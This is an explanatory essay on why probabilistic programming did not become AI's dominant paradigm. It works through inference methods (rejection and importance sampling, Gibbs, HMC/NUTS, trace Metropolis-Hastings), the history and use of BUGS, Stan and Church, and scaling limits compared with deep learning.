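# Why probabilistic programming never became the next paradigm of AI

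## What a probabilistic program is and what was expected of it

Probabilistic programming is a way of building statistical models by writing computer programs. The programmer describes, step by step, how some data might have come about, chance events included, and then supplies the data that someone actually observed. The software works backwards from the data to the hidden causes. A probabilistic programming language, or PPL, is a language or library that provides both a notation for such programs and algorithms for the backward step, which the field calls inference. (In deep learning the same word means running a trained neural network, which is a different thing.)

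Statisticians have used probabilistic programming languages (PPLs) since about 1990. Between roughly 2008 and 2018, many researchers and some funders came to expect that PPLs would become the general way to build artificial intelligence. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, took that place instead. Part of the explanation is that a probabilistic model is easy to state but can be hard to compute with, even in a very small example.

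### A poll of 100 people

In the Oxford lecture slides *Probabilistic Programming and Machine Learning*, Staton asks how likely a side is to win if it leads 51 to 49 in a quick poll of 100 voters. The answer is the probability that its share of the whole electorate exceeds one half, not the 51 per cent share it has in the sample.

A model of the poll needs two assumptions. Before the poll, the true share v could be anything between 0 and 1, with no value more probable than another. Each respondent is then a random draw from the electorate, and so favours the first side with probability v. Statisticians call a story of this kind, which runs forward from hidden quantities to data, a generative model. In a Python-like notation it takes four lines:

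```
share = sample(Uniform(0, 1))
for vote in poll:                  # the 100 real answers
    observe(Bernoulli(share), vote)
return share > 0.5
```

"Bernoulli" is the textbook name for a single yes-or-no outcome with a given probability. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (van de Meent, Paige and colleagues, 2018) defines the two unusual instructions, `sample` and `observe`. `sample` takes a distribution and returns a random draw from it, which represents a quantity that nobody has observed. `observe` takes a distribution and a value, and conditions the program on that value having come from that distribution. Almost every programming language can produce random numbers, but ordinary languages lack `observe` and the machinery that makes it work.

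Bayes' rule says what the program means:

p(v | poll) = p(poll | v) × p(v) / p(poll)

The *prior*, p(v), is the belief about the share before seeing the data, and here it is a flat line. The *likelihood*, p(poll | v), is the probability of the 100 answers for a given share. With 51 answers one way and 49 the other, it is v⁵¹(1 − v)⁴⁹. The *posterior*, p(v | poll), is the belief after seeing the data. The denominator is the *marginal likelihood*, the probability of the poll under the model, averaged over every possible share.

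Multiplying the flat prior by the likelihood gives v⁵¹(1 − v)⁴⁹, which is proportional to the density of the Beta(52, 50) distribution. This distribution has a mean of about 0.51 and a standard deviation of about 0.05. About 57.9 per cent of the area under the density curve lies to the right of one half, so the first side wins with probability 0.58, the figure Staton gives.

The answer depends on the prior, and the program makes that dependence easy to inspect. An analyst who knows that elections in this place are always close could replace `Uniform(0, 1)` with `Beta(500, 500)`, which puts nearly all the probability between 45 and 55 per cent. The chance of winning then drops to 0.52. Most of the appeal is that this takes a one-line change and no derivation. *Probabilistic machine learning and artificial intelligence* (Ghahramani, 2015) describes deriving and coding inference methods as the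 slowest and most error-prone step in modelling, often taking months. Ghahramani expected automation to cut this to minutes or seconds.

### Why inference is the hard part

The poll has an exact answer because the flat prior belongs to the Beta family, and multiplying a Beta curve by this kind of likelihood gives another Beta curve. Most models lack this property, which statisticians call conjugacy. Their marginal likelihood is a sum or integral over every combination of hidden values, usually with no formula to shorten it. Bishop (2013) notes in *Model-based machine learning* that a sum over M hidden variables with K possible values each has K^M terms. For a hundred yes-or-no variables, that is about 10³⁰ terms.

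A PPL has to handle whatever model its user writes, so it needs general-purpose inference methods. The crudest is rejection sampling. The PPL runs the program millions of times, simulating both the share and the 100 votes each time. It discards every run whose simulated poll doesn't match the real one, then counts how often the first side wins in the remaining runs. This method is correct for any model that can produce a match, but its running time depends on what counts as a match.

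Suppose the analyst keeps only the runs with exactly 51 votes for the first side. Under the flat prior, each total from 0 to 100 is equally probable, so the analyst keeps about 1 run in 101. A million runs leave some 9,900, enough to estimate the answer as 0.58 with a standard error of half a percentage point. If the analyst instead requires every simulated voter to match the corresponding real respondent, the probability of keeping a run is the marginal likelihood of the observed sequence, 51! × 49! / 101!, or about 1 in 10³¹. At a billion runs a second, the first match would take around 3 × 10¹⁴ years, more than twenty thousand times the age of the universe.

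Both versions have the same posterior and lead to the same 0.58, because the order of the answers carries no information about v. The extra computation needed to match the exact sequence is therefore wasted. A person sees at once that the total is enough, but a general algorithm has to find such a shortcut or do without it. For richer data there may be no shortcut: if the model is a program that draws a scene and the observation is a photograph, no short list of totals can replace the pixels. Bishop calls rejection sampling too slow for most practical applications. In *Church* (2012, first published in 2008), which introduced the language of that name, Goodman, Mansinghka and colleagues wrote their conditioning instruction as this same loop of running, testing and trying again, and added that it would often be intractable.

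Weighting removes the waste in the poll. In importance sampling, the program no longer invents votes and hopes for a match. It draws a share from the prior, and at each `observe` it multiplies a running weight by the probability of the vote that the real respondent gave. A run that drew v = 0.5 ends with a weight of 0.5¹⁰⁰, and a run that drew v = 0.3 ends with a weight about 14,000 times smaller. The estimate is the total weight of the runs in which the first side wins, divided by the total weight of all runs. The weights are minute, but only their proportions matter, and their average is itself an estimate of the marginal likelihood, which statisticians use to compare models. (When the draws come from the prior, as here, the method also goes by the name of likelihood weighting.)

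This works very well for the poll and removes the factor of 10³¹. By the usual measure of effective sample size, a thousand weighted runs are equivalent to about 175 draws from the true posterior, even though the program conditions on the exact sequence of answers.

It comes back when the posterior sits far from the prior. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting the number of runs needed is about exp(D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior:

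D = average, over the posterior, of log [ p(v | poll) / p(v) ]

D measures how much the data have concentrated belief. In the poll it is about 1.6, so exp(D) is about 5. With 10,000 respondents splitting in the same proportion, exp(D) would be about 50, which is still trivial. Adding unknowns raises it far more. If one program covers fifty districts, each with its own share and its own poll of 100, the divergences add up and the numbers of runs multiply, because a run is useful only if all fifty shares land in the right region at once. The program then needs more than 10³⁴ runs.

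*Bayesian Update with Importance Sampling* (2020) uses a different measure of distance and reaches a similar conclusion, that the task gets harder as the number of dimensions grows, the prior gets vaguer and the measurements get less noisy. Better measurements, which scientists normally want, therefore make the task harder. The simple threshold also depends on the logarithms of the weights staying close to their average. Chatterjee and Diaconis included a term for the spread of these logarithms, and *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) has since given a condition that is both necessary and sufficient.

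This failure is easy to miss because, with too few runs, one lucky run can hold nearly all the weight while the program still prints an ordinary-looking number. Chatterjee and Diaconis show that below the threshold the estimated marginal likelihood tends to be too low, and they warn against judging convergence by the variance measured in the same runs.

Yet the fifty districts are an easy problem because nothing connects them. Software that detected this could solve fifty small polls in turn. Bishop gives a less obvious case, a chain of M variables, each with K possible values, in which each variable depends only on the one before. Summing out one variable at a time reduces the number of steps from exponential in M to about M × K², and the result is still exact. Whether a calculation is feasible often depends on whether the software can identify which parts of the model depend on which.

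### Restricted and universal languages

That in turn depends on what the language lets people write. A restricted language limits the models so that inference stays predictable. Van de Meent and colleagues build one for teaching, in which functions cannot call themselves or take other functions as arguments. Every program therefore has a finite set of random variables, which the software can lay out as a graph before the program runs. Some of the most effective algorithms, including the Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that Stan later used, exploit such a fixed set of variables.

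A universal language drops those limits, so functions may call themselves and a program may make any number of random choices. The textbook's smallest example flips a coin until it comes up heads, with no upper bound on the number of flips. A more practical example is tracking an unknown number of objects in a video. In a restricted language, the modeller has to set a maximum and add variables that switch each possible object on or off, whereas a program in a universal language can create objects as needed. "Universal" here means able to represent every probability distribution that a computer can calculate. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum state the theorem that the mathematical core of Church can do this in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*.

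The designers knew that making a language more expressive makes inference harder. Ghahramani writes that inference in the restricted languages can be much faster. The *Church* paper concedes that flexibility "comes at the cost of substantially increased inference complexity", and that its implementation was not yet efficient enough for typical machine learning. General hardness results support such remarks.

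One response was programmable inference, which lets users adapt the algorithm to their own model. It helps, but it requires users to do some of the work that PPLs were meant to do for them. Blackwell, Kohn and colleagues observe in *Usability of Probabilistic Programming Languages* that even without programmable inference, experts may have to read a model with the underlying algorithm in mind to find out why inference has failed. Users can therefore state a model without thinking about how it is solved only as long as the solver works.

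The table lists the main systems. Each date is the start of work, the first release or the paper that researchers usually cite.

| Year | System | Kind | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | BUGS | Restricted | Bayesian statistics by Monte Carlo |
| 2001 | IBAL | Universal | Functional language in the style of ML |
| 2005 | BLOG | Universal | Worlds with an unknown number of objects |
| 2008 | Church | Universal | Lisp dialect, first aimed at AI and cognitive science |
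| 2009 | Figaro | Universal | Library for the Scala language |
| 2010 | Infer.NET | Restricted | Microsoft compiler that generates inference code |
| 2012 | Stan | Restricted | Statistics, with gradient-based Monte Carlo |
| 2014 | Anglican, Venture, WebPPL | Universal | Relatives of Church; Venture adds programmable inference |
| 2018 | Pyro | Universal, programmable inference | Works with the PyTorch deep learning library |
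| 2019 | Gen | Universal, programmable inference | Lets users combine and customise algorithms |

### Three meanings of "the next paradigm"

In 2012 the machine learning conference NIPS held a two-day workshop on probabilistic programming. The keynote speakers were Josh Tenenbaum, who studies human cognition at MIT; Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley; and Christopher Bishop of Microsoft Research. People at the workshop could agree on the technology and still hope for quite different things from it. The call for papers, *Probabilistic Programming*, asked what would become possible in AI, statistics and cognitive science if models could be hundreds or thousands of lines long. It also asked where general-purpose inference is effective, and how to teach people to write programs that work well without first teaching them to build an inference engine.

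The most modest hope was that working statisticians and scientists would routinely use PPLs to analyze data. In 2018, Van de Meent and colleagues wrote that PPLs were "already transforming the way Bayesian statistical analyses are performed", because an analyst could revise a model without writing a new algorithm each time. Ghahramani expected the same in the sciences, where researchers could quickly build and test rival models of their data. For this use, inference doesn't have to be very fast or handle very large models, since many analyses have a manageable number of unknowns and a statistician can leave a computation running overnight.

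Bishop wanted a general engineering method for machine learning. He argued that practitioners choose from the algorithms they know and adapt the problem to fit. He proposed that they instead write a model for each application and let a compiler produce the code. Microsoft's blurb for his talk *Research in Focus* (2013) called this "a new paradigm for solving machine learning". He already had a working example of the modelling approach in TrueSkill, which Microsoft deployed on Xbox Live in 2005 and which was processing millions of game results a day. The model treats each player's skill as uncertain and adds noise to it to get a performance in one match. The player with the better performance wins, and each result is used to update the skill estimates. TrueSkill converged on players' levels in far fewer games than the Elo system used in chess.

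TrueSkill is good evidence that the method can work at scale, but the problem suited it, because each match involves few variables and bell curves approximate the posterior well enough. Bishop himself ruled out Monte Carlo methods for internet-scale data because they require too much computation. The remaining approximations suit some models much better than others. An engineering method has to be fast on large data and reliable when used by people who are not experts in inference, and it competes with an engineer's other options on both.

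Ghahramani shared the engineering hope and put it more strongly. He wrote in *Nature* that probabilistic programming "could prove revolutionary for machine intelligence and scientific modelling", and noted that DARPA, the US defence research agency, was already funding a major programme. He focused on problems in which uncertainty is central and set aside speech recognition, image classification and the prediction of words in text, where data were plentiful and neural networks were doing well. That was a sensible division of labour in 2015, but today's general-purpose language models grew out of word prediction.

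Van de Meent and colleagues made the boldest engineering argument. They argued that deep learning had advanced so quickly largely because software had taken over the tedious calculation of gradients, the slopes that tell a training algorithm how to adjust a network. They expected PPLs to do the same for probabilistic models by automating inference. But automatic differentiation computes a gradient in a small multiple of the time it takes to run the function itself, whatever the function is, and inference has no similar limit. As the fifty districts show, a few extra lines of model can make inference infeasible, even if a PPL saves the programmer the time of deriving the algorithm.

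The third expectation was that probabilistic programs would provide a theory of human-like thought. Goodman, Tenenbaum and Gerstenberg (2015), in *Concepts in a probabilistic language of thought*, proposed that concepts combine much as words do in a language, and that the content of a thought is a probability distribution over states of the world. Their chapter on probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought suggests that Church, or any other universal PPL, provides a framework for modelling "all human concepts". A restricted language would not be enough, because people reason about indefinitely many things and about what other people are thinking. A Church program can represent the latter by nesting one conditioning operation inside another.

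Slow inference is less of a problem here, at least for the psychology, because a researcher can work out what the theory predicts on small problems and compare that with what people do. Goodman and colleagues describe their own general inference procedure as effective "if not generally practical". But a machine built to think this way must compute its posterior in time to act on it.

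## BUGS and Stan: success in statistics

Probabilistic programming has had its greatest success in statistics, mostly through two restricted languages. The Medical Research Council's Biostatistics Unit in Cambridge began BUGS (Bayesian inference Using Gibbs Sampling) in 1989. The Stan project dates its start at Columbia University to 2011, a year before the first release. Štrumbelj, Bouchard-Côté and colleagues (2024), in *Past, Present and Future of Software for Bayesian Inference*, divide the history of general-purpose Bayesian software into a period of Gibbs sampling, with BUGS as its typical product, and a period of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, with Stan. The designers of both languages matched them to their algorithms, letting users write roughly those models that the algorithm could fit.

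### What each language accepts

In the earlier example, nothing connected the fifty polled districts. A pollster would normally assume that districts in one country resemble each other, to a degree that the polls have to reveal. This makes the model hierarchical. In Stan it looks like this:

```
data {
  array[50] int votes;       // for the first side, out of 100
}
parameters {
  real mu;                   // the typical district
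  real<lower=0> tau;         // how much districts differ
  vector[50] theta;          // each district
}
model {
  mu ~ normal(0, 1);
  tau ~ normal(0, 1);
  theta ~ normal(mu, tau);
  votes ~ binomial_logit(100, theta);
}
```

The program works in log-odds, where 0 means a share of 50 per cent and 0.2 means about 55 per cent. Stan estimates the program's 52 unknowns jointly, so a district with a freak poll gets an estimate closer to the national average than the poll was.

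The BUGS version would have nearly the same four lines at its core, with a loop over the districts. BUGS uses those lines to build a directed graph, with arrows from `mu` and `tau` to every `theta` and from each `theta` to its vote count. The order of the lines does not matter because BUGS does not execute them in sequence. Loops must have fixed bounds, a program can define each variable only once, and there are no conditional statements.

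A Stan program takes numerical values for the 52 unknowns and calculates the logarithm of the product of prior and likelihood, with each `~` line adding a term to the total. One of the language's designers recalls in *The fundamental abstractions underlying BUGS and Stan as probabilistic programming languages* that the team had already chosen Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and so needed a language for defining a differentiable log density. The team noticed only later that this had freed them from graphs, and that Stan could have conditionals, open-ended loops and user-defined functions.

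Stan's algorithm needs slopes, so every unknown has to be continuous. Suppose each district belongs to one of two political blocs, but its membership is unknown. In BUGS the modeller can add a yes-or-no variable for each district, but in Stan they have to write code that sums over the possibilities. That sum has 100 terms if the memberships are independent and may have 2⁵⁰ if each depends on many others. BUGS is also more convenient for missing data, because it determines which variables are known when it receives the data, whereas a Stan program has to declare them in advance. Štrumbelj and colleagues conclude that Stan has not made Gibbs samplers obsolete.

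Neither BUGS nor Stan suits models in which the number of unknowns is unknown. The universal languages allow such models, but in 2024 Štrumbelj and colleagues judged these languages to be "more an object of research than of general practical use".

### Gibbs sampling

Both systems rely on Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a random walk through possible values of the unknowns. In the long run, the walk spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. Each move depends only on the ratio of the posterior at two points, so the marginal likelihood cancels out.

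In Gibbs sampling, the computer starts from arbitrary values and redraws one unknown at a time. It draws a new `mu` from the distribution `mu` would have if everything else were known, then does the same for `tau`, then for each `theta`. These 52 draws make up one sweep, and the computer repeats the sweep thousands of times.

Each draw takes little computation because the graph limits what each variable depends on. The distribution of `mu` depends only on `tau` and the fifty `theta` values, and the distribution of one `theta` depends only on `mu`, `tau` and that district's poll. WinBUGS, the later Windows version, picks a method to match the form of each distribution, with standard routines for textbook distributions and more general ones for irregular ones. A large part of the appeal was that the user has nothing to tune.

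Gibbs sampling slows down badly when unknowns are strongly correlated. If the districts are almost identical, with `tau` at 0.02 (about half a percentage point), a new `mu` has to land within about 0.003 of the current average of the `theta` values. Each `theta` then has to stay within about 0.02 of `mu`, so the whole group moves only slightly in each sweep. A calculation that holds `tau` fixed and approximates the polls with bell curves gives about 200 sweeps for the equivalent of one independent draw of `mu`, compared with about three when `tau` is 0.2.

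OpenBUGS, the open-source version, reduces the problem by drawing some correlated variables together. JAGS, a separate program with a very similar language, does the same. Its developers still maintain it, though work on the BUGS programs has ended. In other cases, users have to rewrite the model so that its unknowns are less correlated.

### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and NUTS

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) moves all the unknowns at once and uses the slope of the posterior to decide where to go. It comes from physics. One imagines the negative logarithm of the posterior as a landscape, so that probable values lie in the valleys, and a ball rolling over it without friction. The ball's position q is the current value of all the unknowns. Its momentum p is an auxiliary quantity of the same dimension. If f(q) is prior times likelihood, the total energy is

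H(q, p) = −log f(q) + ½ pᵀM⁻¹p

where M, the mass matrix, sets how heavy the ball is in each direction. One iteration runs as follows:

1. Draw a fresh random momentum from a normal distribution with covariance M.
2. Simulate the ball's motion in L small steps of size ε. Each step changes the momentum by (ε/2)∇log f(q), moves the position by εM⁻¹p, and changes the momentum again by (ε/2)∇log f(q) at the new position.
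3. Accept the final position with probability min(1, exp(H_start − H_end)). After a rejection, stay put and record the old position again.

For a single unknown whose posterior is a standard bell curve, ∇log f(q) is −q. If the ball starts at q = 1 with momentum 0.5, one step of size 0.5 takes it to q = 1.125, and its momentum falls to −0.03 because it has been climbing. The energy rises from 0.625 to 0.633, so the acceptance probability is 99 per cent. A perfect simulation would leave the energy unchanged, so every move would be accepted, however long. This is why HMC can make distant moves in many dimensions, where a random jump of the same length would almost always land somewhere improbable.

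Štrumbelj and colleagues note that popular Bayesian software did not use the main ideas until they were more than 20 years old. The missing piece had been automatic differentiation of whatever density the user writes.

Tuning remained a problem. If L is too small, the method degenerates into a random walk. If it is too large, the ball rolls back to where it began. Hoffman and Gelman solved this in *The No-U-Turn Sampler* (2011). Their sampler, NUTS, repeatedly doubles the path, forwards or backwards in time at random, until its two ends start to approach each other or it reaches a limit. The path therefore contains 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 steps, and so on. Stan's current version picks the next draw from the points along the whole path, weighted towards those with low energy, instead of using an accept-or-reject test. Stan adjusts the step size and the mass matrix during a warm-up phase and discards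 the draws from that phase.

### Knowing when the answer is wrong

MCMC can fail as quietly as importance sampling, but its users have better alarms.

The usual practice is to run four chains from different starting points and compare them. The statistic R-hat does this for each unknown. If W is the average variance within a chain of n draws, and V is the variance of the chains' averages, then

R-hat = √[ (n − 1)/n + V/W ]

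Chains that have all explored the same distribution give an R-hat close to 1. Two chains that settle around 0 and 1, each with variance 1, give about 1.22. Many users once accepted anything under 1.1, but the common advice today is to distrust values above 1.01. Stan splits each chain in half before comparing, so a chain that is still drifting raises R-hat because its two halves differ.

Effective sample size adjusts the number of draws for the correlation between them. It is the number of draws divided by 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + …), where ρₖ is the correlation between draws k steps apart. If neighbouring draws have a correlation of 0.99 that fades geometrically, as in the slow Gibbs example, 4,000 draws give about as precise an estimate of the mean as 20 independent ones. With an effective size of 400, a common minimum, the standard error of the estimated posterior mean is 5 per cent of the posterior's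 standard deviation.

Divergences, which are specific to HMC, occur when the step is too large for the landscape and the simulated energy rises sharply. In the district model, the valley varies in width. Each `theta` can vary by about 0.14 where `tau` is 0.2, but by only 0.02 where `tau` is 0.02. With a unit mass matrix, the simulation is stable only if the step is less than twice that width. A step of 0.2 works in the wide part but fails in the narrow part, which the sampler then tends to miss. Stan reports the failures, and the user can ask for smaller steps.

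It is often better to define each `theta` as `mu + tau * z`, with `z` drawn from a standard normal distribution. The model is the same, but it is far easier to sample from when the data are weak. A user has to understand how the sampler moves to know this.

The diagnostics can also miss a failure. If a posterior has two separate peaks and all four chains stay in the same one, R-hat is close to 1 and there are no divergent transitions.

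### Sixty-two thousand passes over the data

Each gradient in HMC normally requires a calculation on every observation. Suppose there are a million observations and one chain runs for 2,000 iterations (Stan's default, including warm-up), with 31 gradient steps per iteration. The chain then makes 62,000 passes over the data, or 62 billion gradient calculations on single observations. At a tenth of a second per pass, that takes about 1.7 hours. Running the usual four chains quadruples the computation.

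Engineers commonly train a neural network in a few passes. They split the data into small batches, of perhaps 100 observations, and adjust the network after each one, so a single pass over the million observations gives 10,000 adjustments. Three passes would need about one twenty-thousandth of the work of the chain. Some networks need many more passes, but even at 100 the ratio is still 620 to 1. (The comparison counts passes only; one pass through a large network costs far more than one through a small regression.)

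The extra computation gives the user a posterior. Training a network normally yields one setting of its weights, whereas a Stan run yields thousands of draws, each a plausible setting of all the unknowns together. The pollster estimates the probability that the first side carries at least 26 of the 50 districts as the fraction of draws in which it does.

This program has no single best fit. If every `theta` equals `mu` and `tau` shrinks towards zero, the density grows without limit, so an optimiser moves towards a solution in which all districts are identical. The sampler doesn't move towards that peak in the same way, because the peak is so thin that it contains little probability. But when a million observations bear on a handful of unknowns, sampling takes the most computation and adds the least, because the posterior is usually so narrow that using the best fit alone loses very little.

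Computing gradients on small batches of data takes less work, but it works poorly in HMC. Far from the best fit, nearly all observations push the unknowns in the same direction, so a batch of 100 gives a good estimate of that direction. Inside the bulk of the posterior the pushes nearly cancel, and the random error in a batch gradient exceeds the gradient itself by a factor of roughly √(N/m), for N observations and batches of m. With a million observations and batches of 100, that factor is 100. An optimiser can average such errors away over many small adjustments. In HMC they knock the ball off its path, so its energy is no longer conserved. If the sampler then checks the energy on the full data, it rejects most long moves, and if it skips the check, it draws from the wrong distribution.

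*The Fundamental Incompatibility of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and Data Subsampling* (Betancourt, 2015) analysed several ways of subsampling and concluded that subsampling is generally incompatible with the long, coherent paths that make HMC efficient. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo with Energy Conserving Subsampling* (2017) partly avoids this problem by using the same subset for a whole path and for the acceptance test, so that an estimated energy is still conserved. The paper left extending this approach to NUTS, the method most people use, for future work. Pyro and other libraries that work with neural networks turned instead to variational inference, which works with small batches but gives up the exact posterior.

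Spreading the data over many computers raises a similar difficulty. Bob Carpenter, one of Stan's developers, told The Next Platform that no off-the-shelf solution existed, and that his group was still working out what happens to the estimates when each machine has only part of the data.

Some models don't need a pass through the full data at every step. For a linear regression with normal errors, a few sums of squares and products contain all the relevant information in the data, just as the total of 51 votes did in the first poll. *Probabilistic Programming with Sufficient Statistics for faster Bayesian Computation* (2025) applies this shortcut in Stan.

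### Who uses Stan and PyMC

Stan's main rival in Python is PyMC, which also uses NUTS for continuous unknowns. Štrumbelj and colleagues found that in 2022 the main Python interface to Stan had 30.4 million downloads and the two PyMC packages together had about 5 million, compared with 340 million for matplotlib, the standard Python plotting library. In R, the statisticians' language, Stan's interface had 990,000 downloads and JAGS's had 228,000. The researchers warn that automated downloads and other packages can inflate such counts. Prophet, a forecasting tool that runs on Stan, had 12.3 million downloads and probably accounted for many of Stan's.

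Citations give a better picture of research. By 2021 nearly 35,000 publications in the Scopus database cited the deep learning libraries TensorFlow, PyTorch or Keras, and about 4,600 cited Stan, PyMC or the main packages around them. Most of the gap came from computer science. Outside it the counts were about 8,900 and 3,900, and in some fields the Bayesian packages led:

| Field | Stan, PyMC and related packages | Deep learning libraries |
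|---|---|---|
| Psychology | 798 | 119 |
| Agricultural and biological sciences | 1,275 | 820 |
| Environmental science | 790 | 949 |
| Medicine | 887 | 3,062 |
| Engineering | 394 | 14,323 |
| Computer science | 727 | 29,365 |

Scientists in the fields at the top of the table often have modest amounts of data and want to know the size of an effect and how uncertain it is. In 2020 researchers at Imperial College London used Stan to estimate how much lockdowns and other measures had reduced coronavirus transmission in 11 European countries, and *The Economist* used it to forecast the US presidential election. Carpenter worked with the drug company Novartis on a trial of an eye drug with nearly 2,000 patients. The 2026 Stan conference programme includes talks on sea lice, gut bacteria and tennis, and a workshop on modelling how drugs act in the body.

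Yet most Stan users don't write Stan programs, according to Štrumbelj and colleagues. They use packages such as brms, in which the user specifies a regression with a one-line formula and the package does the rest. More than 140 R packages build on Stan in this way. Stan has succeeded with these users as a way to fit standard models, but people had expected programmers everywhere to write models of their own.

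### Stan in 2025 and 2026

Stan is still under steady development. Stan 2.39, released in May 2026, added an embedded Laplace approximation. For models like the district example, this approximates the distribution of the fifty `theta` values with a bell curve, so the sampler explores only `mu` and `tau`. The September release, 2.40, mostly added new functions and fixed bugs (Ward 2026, *Release of CmdStan 2.40*).

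Some of the larger gains have come from outside the project. Bob Carpenter reported in *Nutpie* (2026) that the Nutpie sampler is usually twice as fast as Stan's own on Stan models and as PyMC's on PyMC models, entirely because it learns a better mass matrix. Carpenter and Ward (2026) have since released Walnutpie, which addresses the main cause of divergences because it can shorten its steps partway through a path when the posterior narrows.

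GPUs, the chips on which engineers train neural networks, have helped less than one might expect. They are fastest when thousands of identical calculations run side by side, but NUTS paths differ in length. *Bayesian Posteriors with Stellar Population Synthesis on GPUs* (2025), a study of galaxy models, reports that thousands of parallel NUTS chains had to wait for the slowest one. Plain HMC with a fixed number of steps did better. A GPU machine was some 15 times faster than an ordinary one with more than about 1,000 chains, but slower with fewer than 100, and a typical Stan user runs four.

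Stan therefore uses the GPU differently, to compute the log density of a single model with a lot of data. In *Amortized Inference & GPUs for Stan* (2026), a Learning Bayesian Statistics podcast episode recorded at the Stan conference, the developer Steve Bronder explains that Stan still runs the rest of the algorithm on the CPU and loses time moving data between the CPU and the GPU. The team wants to move the whole algorithm to the GPU.

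The same episode covers amortised inference, in which a neural network trains on simulated datasets so that it can produce an approximate posterior for a new dataset almost at once. Stan users get this from a separate library, BayesFlow, whose second version Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) describe in *BayesFlow 2*. In a test in *From Mice to Trains* (2026), training the network took 38 minutes, while Stan took 33 minutes to fit 500 datasets one after another. The network then needed less than a second for each new dataset. At those speeds, the network saves time overall only after about 580 datasets, so the method suits people who fit one model repeatedly and is of little use to someone with a single trial to analyse. The network's estimates of the three parameters closely matched Stan's, though its estimates of the log-likelihood were less well calibrated.

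Paul Bürkner, who created brms and now works on BayesFlow, expects MCMC to remain more accurate and trustworthy wherever it can run. He worries most about real data that look like none of the simulations, which happens when the model is wrong. The BayesFlow team trains a second network to compress each dataset into a few summary numbers, and treats unusual values as a warning.

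## Church and the languages in which any program can be a model

Church, the universal language of Goodman and colleagues, doesn't require a model's unknowns to be specified in advance, whereas BUGS and Stan do. A Church program can randomly choose which random choices to make next, and it can build and run other programs. The closest older language is Pfeffer's IBAL. In Church, running a program means drawing a sample from its distribution, so users can define conditioning as an ordinary function.

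Among Church's later relatives, Venture is another Lisp descendant, Anglican runs inside Clojure, a modern Lisp, and WebPPL brings the same ideas to JavaScript.

### A sack of parcels

Suppose a sealed sack of parcels stands on a scale that reads 12.0 kg, and nobody knows how many parcels are inside. In the notation of the poll example, a model might look like this:

```
def unpack():
    weight = sample(Uniform(0, 10))       # kilograms
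    if sample(Bernoulli(0.5)):            # another parcel?
        return [weight] + unpack()
    return [weight]

parcels = unpack()
observe(Normal(sum(parcels), 0.1), 12.0)  # the scale
return len(parcels)
```

The function `unpack` draws the weight of one parcel and then flips a coin to decide whether to call itself again. Half of all runs stop at one parcel, a quarter at two, an eighth at three, and so on without an upper limit. The scale has a standard error of 0.1 kg.

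No fixed graph can represent this program exactly, because the number of weights is random. The example can still be solved by hand. A single parcel can't weigh more than 10 kg, so there are almost certainly at least two. The posterior probability is 66 per cent for two parcels, 27 per cent for three and 6 per cent for four.

### Listeners, speakers and programs as data

Some models need a random property to persist. In Church, two calls to `flip` give independent answers, but a person's strength should be the same each time the program refers to it. The function `mem` stores the first answer and returns it from then on. *The Principles and Practice of Probabilistic Programming* (Goodman, 2013) uses it in a model of tug-of-war. Each person has a lasting strength, is lazy in 30 per cent of matches, and pulls half as hard when lazy. The team with the greater total pull wins. The program is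 only a few lines long and covers any set of people, teams and matches without a list drawn up in advance. In experiments, its predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.98.

Church uses nested conditioning to represent how people reason about each other. For example, suppose Ann tells Ben that some of the biscuits are gone. Before she spoke, Ben thought it equally likely that all of them or only part of them were gone, and he knows that Ann could have said either "some" or "all".

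- A literal listener learns nothing from "some", which is true in both cases, and stays at 50 per cent.
- Ann chooses words that would lead a literal listener to the truth. If all the biscuits were gone, "all" would always do so and "some" only half the time, so she would say "all" with probability 2/3. If only part were gone, she would have to say "some".
- Ben asks which situation would have made Ann say "some". The probabilities are 1 if part of the biscuits are gone and 1/3 if all of them are, so he concludes with 75 per cent confidence that some are left.

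Ben's conclusion matches what people usually mean by "some", although the program defines the word only as "at least one". Goodman reports that versions of this model predict human judgements closely. But nesting multiplies the number of tries required. If each of the three levels needed a thousand tries to satisfy its condition, the outermost answer would need a billion. Storing and reusing intermediate answers makes this small model manageable. According to the *Bachelor's thesis on generative probabilistic programming* (2014), Venture and Anglican did not yet support such nesting.

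A Church program is a list that other Church programs can take apart or assemble. A recursive function can therefore generate random programs, and a query can select those that would have produced the observed data. Goodman and colleagues proposed this as a way to learn programs from examples, using one program as the prior over others. *Applications of Probabilistic Programming* (2015) tried the idea on a small scale by learning code that draws samples from one-dimensional distributions.

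### Changing one choice at a time

Church needed an inference method that would work for all of these programs. Goodman and colleagues used a form of Markov chain Monte Carlo called Metropolis–Hastings, which they applied to the program's trace, the record of all random choices in one run. In its simplest version it works as follows:

1. Run the program once and record its trace.
2. Pick one of the recorded choices at random and draw a new value for it.
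3. Rerun the program. Wherever it makes a choice that the old run also made, reuse the old value. Wherever it makes a new one, draw a value.
4. Accept the new trace with probability min(1, R), and otherwise keep the old one. Then return to step 2.

For the sack, with all new values drawn from the prior,

R = (number of choices in old trace / number in new trace) × (new likelihood / old likelihood)

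The first factor corrects for the fact that a longer trace offers more choices to pick from in step 2. (In other programs, changing one choice can alter the probabilities of choices that the sampler reuses, and R then includes those ratios too.)

Step 3 requires a way to recognise "the same choice" in two different runs. Wingate, Stuhlmueller and Goodman (2011), in *Lightweight Implementations of Probabilistic Programming Languages Via Transformational Compilation*, solved this by naming each choice after its position in the execution, such as "the weight drawn in the second call to `unpack`". Their method can turn any programming language into a probabilistic one, which made it much easier to create languages related to Church.

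Suppose the current trace has parcels of 8 and 4 kg, and the sampler changes the first coin flip from yes to no:

| Choice | Old trace | Proposed trace |
|---|---|---|
| First weight | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Another parcel? | yes | **no** |
| Second weight | 4.0 | does not exist |
| Another parcel? | no | does not exist |
| Total | 12.0 | 8.0 |

The program now stops after the first parcel, so it never reaches the second weight or the second flip. The new total is 40 standard errors below the reading. The likelihood falls by a factor of about 10³⁴⁷ and the sampler rejects the proposal.

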